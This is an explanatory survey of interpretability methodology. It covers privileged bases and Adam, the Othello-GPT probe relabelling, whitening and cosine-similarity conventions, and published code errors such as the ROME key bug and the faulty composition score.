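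A count like this depends on the cutoff, so they also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the variance. A vector pointing in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution. A vector with one entry of 10, fifty of 1 and fifty of −1 has a kurtosis of about 25. The model's activations had kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A high value is evidence of a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out, because the features could be normally distributed.

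The researchers then tested possible causes one at a time:

- **Layer normalization.** They trained a model with RMSNorm and a single gain shared by all entries, which treats every rotated set of axes alike. The large entries remained.
- **Rounding.** They rotated the weights of this trained model. The change in its loss was tiny compared with the difference between training runs.
- **Computing and storing in the same axes.** They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and every layer. It performed as well as the original. The kurtosis in the stream fell to about 3, but it was still high in the axes in which the layers did their computing.

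When every layer had its own random rotation, the model again trained equally well, and almost no large entries appeared, even in the layers' own axes. The model therefore doesn't need special axes to train well, and something in training creates them when the layers share a set of axes.

The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so the result depends on the axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (−1, −0.1). On its first step, Adam moves both weights up by about the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). In the axes rotated by R, the gradient is (−0.52, −0.86), and Adam again moves in the direction (1, 1). In the original axes, this direction is (1.4, −0.2), so the second weight now moves down. Plain gradient descent would take the same step whichever axes were used.

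Elhage and colleagues said they had not conclusively shown that Adam was responsible. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the large entries in a model with 12 million parameters and found no privileged basis after replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent. This strengthens the case, though the model was very small. A theorem in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with the same explanation. It concerns LoRA, a fine-tuning method that stores each weight change as a product of two thin matrices. Many changes of coordinates between the two matrices leave their product the same, but with shared settings, Adam's updates are compatible only with signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip their signs.

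A researcher may have good reason to study a large entry in a released model. But the entry stands out because of how the model was trained, and a rotated copy of the model without that large entry would give the same probabilities for every text.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. When they removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, the error on the full range of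 games was only 0.02%, so memorization can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream, to find out whether the network keeps track of the board. Linear probes had an error of at least 20.4% in every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%, against 25.4% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

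*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network but instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was enough to classify the discs accurately. The table shows each probe's lowest error across all layers.

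| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The two groups evaluated their probes on different games, which may explain why the figures in the first two rows differ.

Alternating turns can hide a linear representation, as in this example with a single square. Suppose the network stores a number a for the square, which is +1 if the disc there belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose it also stores t, which is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

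| Player to move | Disc | t | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | +1 | +1 |
| black | white | +1 | −1 |
| white | black | −1 | −1 |
| white | white | −1 | +1 |

The sign of a separates "mine" from "yours" perfectly. A linear probe that separates black from white would need a score pa + qt + c that is positive in both rows with a black disc and negative in both rows with a white one. The scores of the two black rows add to 2c, and so do those of the two white rows, so c would have to be both positive and negative. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four rows right. A nonlinear probe can use the product a × t, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. In his blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probe had learned something like this.

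The size of the linear probes' error fits this explanation. About half the squares are filled in an average position, and a linear probe can tell filled squares from empty ones fairly easily. If it then guessed the colours at random, it would get about a quarter of all squares wrong. Nanda also trained linear probes only on positions with the same player to move. These probes told black from white almost perfectly, and they worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once he swapped black and white in their outputs.

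He started with individual neurons rather than the labels, and noticed that some fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on even moves. According to the post, before the result the researcher Chris Olah had predicted a hidden linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

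Both groups also tested whether the network uses the board that their probes read. Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the nonlinear probe reported a changed square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves among the predictions and missing legal moves as errors. The average number of errors per position fell from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game can reach.

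Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors on average, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which suggests that the network itself works with "mine" and "yours".

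Most of the 2022 paper still holds. Its error rates are correct for its labels, and colour is a nonlinear function of the activations. The network does represent the board, and the interventions showed that this representation affects its moves. The paper was wrong to conclude that a board with no linear code for black and white has no simple linear code at all. That conclusion depended on a convention, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other. The mistake was not a coding error, the paper was not retracted, and Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the earlier ones.

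The linear board representation also does not fully explain the network. Late in the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty, but changing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in those positions.

A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found almost the same accuracy for linear probes with the new labels, rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in later ones. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used other methods to test the wider claim that language models learn the board from moves alone. It reports that models predicted the next move well after training on many games, and it does not overturn the relabelling result.

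Whether a code counts as linear can depend on which quantity a researcher takes it to represent. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron in a model of gravity whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The activation is linear in squared distance, which Newton's formula uses, but nonlinear in distance. But a researcher who tries enough labels may find one that a linear probe fits by luck, or one that the network doesn't use. Testing the chosen labels on new data guards against a lucky fit, and an intervention like the ones on Othello-GPT shows whether changing the labelled quantity changes the output.

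## Whitening, outlier dimensions and cosine similarity

Rotating a model's hidden vectors doesn't change the angles between them, but stretching one axis can. Researchers often call two concepts similar or orthogonal (perpendicular) based on the cosine between their vectors. Both descriptions depend on how the coordinates are scaled, and the model's outputs don't determine that scale for the vectors in the unembedding.

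### Angles need an inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines all lengths and angles. The most familiar one is the dot product. Any invertible matrix A gives another:

⟨u, v⟩ = (Au) · (Av).

Suppose the unembedding has the vector (1, 1) for *Paris* and (1, −1) for *Rome*. Their dot product is 0, so they are orthogonal. If A stretches the first axis by a factor of 3, the vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is now 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine similarity is 0.8. The angle between them has shrunk from 90° to about 37°.

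The stretch doesn't change any output if the text's vector is rescaled to compensate. If a text's final vector is (2, 1), the logits of *Paris* and *Rome* are 3 and 1. Dividing the vector's first entry by 3 gives (0.67, 1), and with the stretched token vectors the logits are still 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. This works for every invertible A, because only the unembedding uses the vector after the final normalization. The angle between two tokens' vectors therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of A, even though the dot product of a text's vector with a token's vector does not.

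### The claim about hierarchies and categories

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, chose A by whitening. If γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, the whitened vector is

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − average of γ),

where the average and the covariance run over the whole vocabulary and every token counts equally. The whitened vectors have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.

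Park and colleagues make this choice because they want a concept's vector to change that concept without changing others. Adding the vector for *animal* to a text's final vector, for example, should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird or affecting unrelated concepts such as the text's language. They look for an inner product that makes concepts orthogonal if a model can vary them independently, and estimate it by whitening.

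Their theorems assume that perfect vectors of this kind exist. Every animal word then has the same dot product with the animal vector, and every other word has a dot product of 0. This also gives the vector a natural length, equal to the projection of an animal word onto it. For a parent concept w and a child concept z, it follows that

ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0.

In other words, the vector for *mammal* is the vector for *animal* plus a part perpendicular to it. This follows mostly from the definition, which already requires that adding the *animal* vector not change choices among animals. Park and colleagues say that training is unlikely to produce such exact vectors, so whether real models come close has to be measured.

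They tested Gemma 2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. From WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, they took 593 groups of nouns and 364 of verbs. They estimated each group's vector with a method that gives roughly the average of its words' whitened vectors. The cosine between the parent's vector and the difference "child minus parent" was close to 0 across the hierarchy, and the results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. When they subtracted the overall average but skipped the whitening, the cosines were no longer close to 0.

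The second claim concerned categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish. According to the abstract of the 2024 workshop version, simple categories are represented as simplices, the family of shapes that includes triangles and tetrahedra. In the final version, categories are polytopes by definition. It still includes a proof that some categories form simplices, but the proof assumes that the model can give the category's members any mixture of probabilities.

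### The same shapes from nonsense

A blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reran the code on words for emotions and on five groups of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The nonsense groups gave the same right angles and simplices as the animals. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the criticism in 2025 in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which calls the findings "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They also obtained the shapes from an untrained, random unembedding, and they argue that whitening makes almost everything almost orthogonal.

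How far whitening does this depends on the number of vectors k and the number of dimensions n.

**No more vectors than dimensions.** Let X be the table with one centred vector per row. Its covariance is XᵀX/k. Some directions have no variance, and whitening ignores them. The dot products between the whitened vectors Y are then

YYᵀ = k · X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ = k · I − J,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. (The second step assumes that the vectors have no linear dependence except the one that centring creates.) Every whitened vector has squared length k − 1, and every pair has a dot product of −1, so the cosine of every pair is −1/(k − 1). That is −0.2 for 6 vectors and −0.001 for 1,000. The original vectors have dropped out of the formula. Whatever their meanings, whitening turns them into the corners of a perfectly regular simplex.

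When there are more vectors than dimensions, whitening fixes only averages. It makes the tokens' average squared projection onto any direction equal to 1. Adding this up over n perpendicular directions gives an average squared length of n. A typical token therefore has length √n and a cosine of about 1/√n with any given direction, which is 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. *Dog* and *cat* can still have a cosine of 0.5 if most other pairs are close to 0. Gemma has about 125 tokens per dimension, so whitening does not erase the relations between its words.

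A simplex is weak evidence in either case. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and a few points in 2,048 dimensions will almost never line up by chance.

The nonsense groups also looked like real clusters because the plots show the same words that determined the axes. Suppose 100 unrelated tokens have perpendicular vectors of length √2048 ≈ 45. Their average has length 4.5, and each of the 100 tokens has a projection of 4.5 onto it, while the projection of a typical token from the rest of the vocabulary is between −1 and 1. The group appears far from everything else although its members have nothing in common. A new word from the same nonsense group would have a projection near 0. Park and colleagues also used all of a concept's words to estimate the vectors in their animal plots, so these plots can't distinguish animal groups from nonsense groups.

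### What the baselines settle

One of the paper's authors replied under the blog post, agreed that the first version had too few baselines, and pointed to a second version that added them. In one of the new tests, Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The held-out words scored near 1, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for the rest. When the researchers randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words scored near 0, so the shuffled vectors failed the test.

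The baselines for the parent–child relation are harder to read. Near-orthogonality alone would make this relation fail. If ℓ_w and ℓ_z are perpendicular, then ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) is minus the squared length of ℓ_w, and with equal lengths the cosine is −0.71. The relation also holds automatically, however, if all of the child's words are among the parent's. Take six unrelated words with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Let the parent be the average of all six and the child the average of the first three. The parent's squared length is 1/6 and its dot product with the child is also 1/6, so the difference is exactly 0. (Using sums instead of averages gives 3 − 6 = −3, so the choice of length matters too.)

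Park and colleagues derive this effect in a similar way and call it set inclusion. To break it, they drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept. The table compares their results with the values calculated for perpendicular word vectors.

| Comparison | Cosine expected if all word vectors are perpendicular | Cosine in Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Real vectors, parent picked at random | −0.71 for equal lengths | far from 0 |
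| Shuffled vectors, all words | 0 | close to 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, separate 70% samples | −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, −0.19 if three times | about −0.2 |
| Real vectors, separate 70% samples | same as the row above | close to 0 |

The last row is the paper's best evidence. Perpendicular vectors would give about −0.2, so the words of a real concept must share a direction that also appears in words outside the sample. This is a fact about the trained unembedding, so the result is not trivial. The row is weaker evidence for a hierarchy. If someone picked half of the animal words at random and called them a child concept, both averages would contain the shared animal direction, their difference would be mostly noise, and the cosine should again be close to 0.

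Park and colleagues read too much into the first row when they take it as a sign that high dimensionality can't explain the result. A random parent would fail even if every vector were perpendicular to every other.

In their blog post, the critics also found joy at right angles to sadness and objected that opposites should point in opposite directions. One of the authors replied that the plot had not used an estimated vector for joy, and reported a cosine of 0.22 between the two concepts. That is ten times the typical 0.022, so the whitened vectors are neither orthogonal nor opposed. The authors also argued that some texts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. The critics still worried about steering, where a researcher may want to subtract joy to get sadness.

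Park and colleagues tested a form of steering by adding the direction from *plant* to *animal*. This raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, while reptile words moved by only −0.06 relative to mammal words. However, the reptile–mammal shifts had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for many individual pairs of words changed considerably. The test also uses only arithmetic on the unembedding, so the shift is the same for every text.

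The claim that language models encode hierarchies as right angles is a *contested result*. The angles depend on a convention, whitening, as the paper's own comparison without it shows. The theorems hold under their assumptions. The simplices in the plots carry little information, but the tests on held-out words show structure that random groups lack.

### Later tests of whitening

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the structure is real but explain it differently. Words that are close in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. For a small family of organism words, each extra step in the hierarchy multiplied their measure of co-occurrence by about 0.29. They prove that if co-occurrence falls with distance like this, the leading principal components of word vectors built from it separate broad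 branches, such as animals and plants, and later components separate finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in vectors from word2vec, a much simpler method, and in Gemma 2B's unembedding, and reached similar conclusions with and without whitening. On this account, approximate orthogonality follows from counts of word pairs, without any special mechanism for hierarchies in the model.

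Whitening may also remove information. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares words' positions along semantic features with human ratings, with and without Park and colleagues' transformation. It concludes that the mild departures from orthogonality in ordinary embeddings reflect meaning rather than noise.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether whitening helps carry a concept's direction from one language to another. They whitened the vectors of both languages, found the rotation that best matched them, and compared the transported direction with the one measured in the target language. As a control, they replaced the covariance with a fake one with the same variances along random directions. Over 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3% of cases and fake whitening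 did so in 51.0%, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.95). The particular directions that whitening picks out therefore gave no measurable benefit in this task.

The test does not cover hierarchies, and its version of whitening differed from Park and colleagues'. Acharya and colleagues did not subtract the average, used only the tokens of one language at a time, and added 0.1 to the variance in every direction. If the real variances are much smaller than 0.1, adding 0.1 makes whitening almost the same as multiplying every vector by the same number, which would favour a null result.

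Park and colleagues say that their technique works only at the final layer. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) nevertheless tests it on activations, using mathematical concepts where one includes another, as rings include fields. With Park and colleagues' estimator and whitened activations, the cosine that should be 0 was between −0.67 and −0.68. For unrelated concepts it was −0.70. Both are close to −0.71, the value this cosine takes when the two concepts' vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The parent and child vectors were therefore nearly perpendicular, and the predicted relation failed. Gangloff notes that these concepts have names of several tokens and that texts define them, whereas the original work used single words. The failure limits how far the claim extends but does not refute it for the unembedding.

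### One large coordinate

Whitening makes vectors look less alike. Without it, they can look too much alike. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average would be about 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but in GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone.

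A single coordinate can produce such a cone. Consider

u = (20, 1, 2, −1) and v = (20, −1, −2, 1).

The last three entries are exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. But the dot product of the full vectors is 400 − 6 = 394 and each squared length is 406, so their cosine is 0.97. The contribution of coordinate i to a cosine is

uᵢvᵢ / (|u| · |v|),

which is 0.985 for the first coordinate and −0.015 for the other three together.

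One coordinate can do the same in a vector of realistic size. GPT-2 Small has 768 entries. Suppose that 767 of them are unrelated between words and have a typical size of 1, while the last has the same value x for every word. The average cosine between two words is then about x²/(x² + 767):

| Value of the large entry | Average cosine between unrelated words |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 34 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.93 |
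| 276 | 0.99 |

Ethayarajh corrected for the cone by subtracting the average cosine of random words from the other measurements. Subtraction shifts the baseline but doesn't fix the scale. If two words share a large entry of 100, their cosine is 1 when their other entries are identical, 0.93 when those entries are unrelated, and 0.86 when they are opposite. Differences in meaning therefore span only 0.14, instead of the usual range from −1 to 1.

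Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. A few "rogue dimensions", often one to three, dominated the similarity, but they were not the dimensions that mattered most to the models' behaviour. Acharya and colleagues note that researchers have often linked such outliers to token frequency.

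A simple remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its average over many texts and then dividing by its standard deviation. If the first coordinate in the example averages 20 and the others average 0, subtracting the averages leaves (0, 1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, −2, 1), whose cosine is −1. Dividing matters when one coordinate varies much more than the others. If every coordinate averages 0, but the first has a standard deviation of 20 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, subtraction leaves the cosine at 0.97. Division then gives (1, 1, 2, −1) and (1, −1, −2, 1), whose cosine is −0.71. Timkey and van Schijndel report that similarities between standardized vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better than raw cosines did.

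The narrow cone depends on a normalization convention. Ethayarajh's cosines are correct for the raw vectors, and rotating the axes would not remove the cone, but standardizing the coordinates largely removes it. The cone also provides little information about the other 760 or so coordinates.

Standardizing each coordinate is also a convention, and unlike the raw cosine, its result depends on the choice of axes. If a random rotation spreads the large coordinate over all entries, subtracting each entry's mean still removes a constant offset. But if the large coordinate varies strongly, dividing each entry by its standard deviation can no longer isolate it. Whitening can still isolate it because it rescales along the directions of high variance, even when they don't line up with the axes.

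The directions that these methods shrink may carry information. Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize parts of speech from activations, using either the 10% of directions in which the unembedding varies most or the 10% in which it varies least. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 62.8% with the first set and 57.6% with the second. Six of the eight models showed this pattern, and the two Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse. In those six, scaling down the high-variance directions would make cosine similarity less sensitive to grammar, which helps when studying word meaning but could hide grammatical differences when studying syntax.

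## Code errors that changed published interpretability results

Sometimes the code behind a paper computes something different from the paper's formula. The clearest example is one diagram in the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, where a software library evaluated a correct formula incorrectly. Such errors differ from the effects of whitening and standardization, which can change a conclusion even when every calculation is correct.

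### Measuring what one head reads from another

The diagram describes a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. A head in the second layer can read what a first-layer head wrote to the residual stream, and can use it in its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. They measured K-composition with the ratio

‖W_QK · W_OV‖_F / (‖W_QK‖_F · ‖W_OV‖_F),

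where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K belongs to the second-layer head and W_OV = W_O W_V to the first-layer head. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The ratio is 0 if the second head's keys read nothing that the first head writes, and it can't exceed 1.

Unrelated heads still score above 0. If two matrices have random orientations in a residual stream with d entries, the squared ratio averages 1/d. With 768 entries, a typical ratio is about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues therefore measured the average for random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it.

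Neither rescaling W_Q against W_K nor rotating the residual stream changes this score, and multiplying all of W_QK by 10 cancels in the ratio.

### A shortcut that works for traces but not for norms

With 768 entries in the residual stream, W_QK and W_OV have about 590,000 entries each. But each is the product of two thin matrices, because a head typically works with only 64 or 128 numbers at a time. To save time, the team's library moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other:

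W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V → W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ.

For a head that works with 64 numbers, the first product is a 768 × 768 matrix and the second is only 64 × 64. Both have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the shortcut is valid for those. It is not valid for the Frobenius norm, as two small matrices show:

A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]].

Here AB contains only zeros, while BA equals A.

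| | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0 | 0 |
| Eigenvalues | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Frobenius norm | 0 | 1 |

Since A and B each have norm 1, reversing their order changes the ratio from its lowest possible value to its highest. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the programmer may have assumed that the eigenvalue rule also applies to singular values, which determine the Frobenius norm.

### What the faulty score measured

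Heads that pass on a single number show what the library computed instead. The four matrices are then vectors: q and k for the second-layer head, o and v for the first-layer head. The correct score is

|cos(k, o)|,

which measures how well the second head's key reads what the first head wrote. Moving q to the other end of the product gives

|cos(k, o)| × |cos(v, q)|.

The extra factor measures whether the second head's query reads the same direction that the first head copies from.

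Induction heads score highly on both factors. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It relies on a first-layer head that copies each token's identity to the next position. The induction head's key reads this copy and its query reads the current token's identity, so the two can match. If the cosines for this pair of heads are 0.8 and 0.9, for example, the faulty score is 0.72 instead of 0.8. For a pair that composes differently, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.1, it is only 0.08. The bug therefore kept the induction circuit visible and filtered out other kinds of composition.

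Elhage and colleagues concluded from the faulty diagram that the model had significant K-composition with only one first-layer head, and no significant Q- or V-composition. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

The link to the previous-token head is as important as before. The explanation of induction heads also had support that didn't involve the norm. These heads followed repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which words follow each other don't help. In a separate ablation experiment, V-composition contributed little to the model's predictions. The team's eigenvalue calculations used the shortcut where it is valid, and only this diagram was wrong.

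This is an *acknowledged error*. A short notice directly above the diagram points to a longer one at the end of the article, which shows both versions of the plot. The main text still contains the original diagram and the sentence about a single first-layer head, so a reader who skips the short notice will get the old conclusion.

### The wrong GELU in OpenAI's neuron explanations

A second case is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper that used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2. According to a second-hand description of an erratum, the paper computed the activations with a different version of the GELU function. For GPT-2 Small, the differences were reportedly 0.0090 at the median and 0.1736 at the 99.9th percentile. It is unclear from the description whether any conclusion changed, and the figures need checking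 against OpenAI's own notice before anyone relies on them.

GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Because that probability is slow to compute, programmers often use an approximation:

| Version | Formula | Value at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | x · Φ(x) | 1.9545 |
| Tanh | ½x · [1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³))] | 1.9546 |
| Sigmoid | x / (1 + e^(−1.702x)) | 1.9357 |

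For the same input, these versions never differ by much more than 0.02. If the erratum concerns two of them, a difference of 0.17 must have built up over several layers, because small changes in one layer alter the inputs to the next.

Small differences like these are easy to mistake for rounding error. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* suggests repeating both calculations with 64-bit numbers. Differences due to rounding shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while those caused by a bug stay the same size.

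How much the wrong GELU could affect the results depends on how the study used the activations. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team ran 60,000 text excerpts through the model and selected the five with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4 received the tokens of these excerpts with their activations and wrote a description of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4 used the description to predict activations on new texts, and the team based the score on the correlation between predicted and real activations.

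A correlation barely changes if the errors are small compared with the neuron's normal variation. If the errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correct and faulty activations have a correlation of 0.999. For a neuron that varies by only 0.01, the correlation drops to 0.71. Descriptions of strongly active neurons would probably still hold, while weakly active neurons could get different top excerpts and scores. The study's main subject was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers instead of GPT-2 Small's 12, so the figures for GPT-2 Small don't give the size of the error in GPT-2 XL.

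Mistakes in published data can also carry over into later work. Lee and colleagues tested new prompts on 3,880 neurons by comparing the resulting descriptions with those OpenAI had released, and they used OpenAI's scores to choose some of the neurons.

### Facts that seemed impossible to edit

A bug hid structure in the composition diagram, whereas a bug in a model-editing method created a phenomenon that several groups later studied.

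Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes one fact in a language model by altering one weight matrix W in an MLP. A prompt such as "The president of the USA is" produces a vector of neuron activations, the key k. The edit makes the matrix turn this key into a new vector v, which stands for the new answer. The published update is

Δ = (v − Wk) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

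where C describes how keys vary over ordinary text. The denominator is a normalization that makes (W + Δ)k exactly equal to v. To make the edit work in different contexts, k is an average over versions of the prompt with random text in front.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, compared this equation with the released code. In two places the code used the key of the bare prompt, k°, instead of the average:

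Δ_code = (v − Wk°) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°).

The original denominator is a squared length under an inner product like those in the section on whitening, so it is positive for any nonzero key. The denominator in the code is the inner product of two different vectors, so it can be close to zero. For example, if C is the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and k° = (0.02, 1), the denominator is 1 in the equation but 0.02 in the code. This makes the update 50 times larger if the vectors in the first bracket are similar.

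The usual test for a successful edit would miss this. Multiplying Δ_code by k° gives exactly v − Wk°, so the edited matrix still produces v for the bare prompt, however large the update is. The original code made the new fact more probable than the old one in 99.9% of 5,000 separate edits of the model GPT-J.

Several groups, including one with two of the *Rebuilding ROME* researchers, had reported "disabling edits", single facts whose insertion made a model lose its abilities and repeat one word. Gupta and colleagues found no reason for this in the equation, and the sudden collapses disappeared when they used the average key everywhere. They then made 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J. The overall score, which combines success on the prompt, success on paraphrases and the preservation of unrelated facts, was 57.5 with the original code and 80.2 with the corrected code.

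*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also traces the failures to inconsistent keys. It measures the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The table gives the highest perplexity after any of the edits that had caused a collapse.

| Model | Before editing | Original code | Consistent keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,084.7 | 70.7 |
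| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.2 | 10,574.8 | 33.2 |

ROME still succeeds at single edits after the code is corrected. Its overall score on separate edits of GPT-J was 89.3 with the original code and 92.2 with the corrected code. The claim that some facts can't be edited without destroying the model no longer holds, although the corrected method still degrades a model gradually over many edits.

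Outsiders demonstrated the error, a mismatch between code and equation. Neither paper reports that ROME's developers admitted it, so it does not meet the definition of an acknowledged error.

### A flaw in the training task

Code can also run as written but train a network on a different task from the one the researchers intended. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a toy network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 separate ReLU functions. This looked like computation in superposition, where a network computes more functions than it has neurons.

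*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the original network's good result to noise in its residual stream, which had the same effect as mixing the inputs together in the target outputs. The network's advantage grew with more mixing and vanished without it. Its measured performance stands, but is no longer good evidence that it computed 100 functions. The "probably" in the title fits a reinterpretation better than an erratum, so the case belongs with the *contested results*.

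### Smaller corrections

Some acknowledged errors had little effect on any claim about a network. One involved "ghost grads", a method that gives an extra training signal to dead features, the features of a sparse autoencoder that no longer activate. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that a bug had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so all of them received the signal. Removing the bug made the training loss worse. The bug's results gave nobody a reason to look for a mistake, and neither did those of the faulty composition score, which picked out the induction circuit clearly.

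Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) recommends random starting weights for autoencoders between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of entries in the input. An earlier version misprinted the range as −1/n to 1/n. For n = 4,096, anyone who followed that version would have started with weights 64 times too small.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a paper on probes and sparse autoencoders, corrected the highlighting in a table and replaced standard deviations with standard errors. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the average across runs, and equals the standard deviation between runs divided by √(number of runs). With 25 runs, a standard deviation of 0.10 becomes a standard error of 0.02, so readers need to know which one a table reports.

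| Correction | How the error came to light | Where the notice is | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition diagram | not stated | above the diagram and at the end of the article | more composition than first reported |
| ROME's keys | outsiders compared code and equation | in papers by other researchers | "disabling edits" came from the code |
| Ghost grads | not stated | in a later monthly update | training results only |
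| Starting weights | not stated | at the top of the corrected note | none reported |
| Standard errors | not stated | in the acknowledgements | none, according to the paper |

The notices for the composition diagram and the starting weights are hard to miss. But few readers would look in the acknowledgements for a correction to a table, and readers of the original ROME paper have no reason to expect that two other papers explain the collapses.

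### Retractions for other reasons

No formal retraction of an interpretability paper over a sign, normalization or plotting convention has been found. Journals have retracted at least two papers that apply explanation methods, but neither notice gives a miscalculated explanation as the reason. In *Retraction Note* (Qayyum, Jamil and colleagues, 2024), the editor of *Fire Ecology* withdrew a study of wildfire risk that used SHAP, a method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, citing concerns that include irregularities in submission, authorship and peer review. *Retraction Notice* (Patel and Shah, 2024) concerns a paper on explaining rainfall predictions, which the publisher suspected of being nonsensical computer-generated text.

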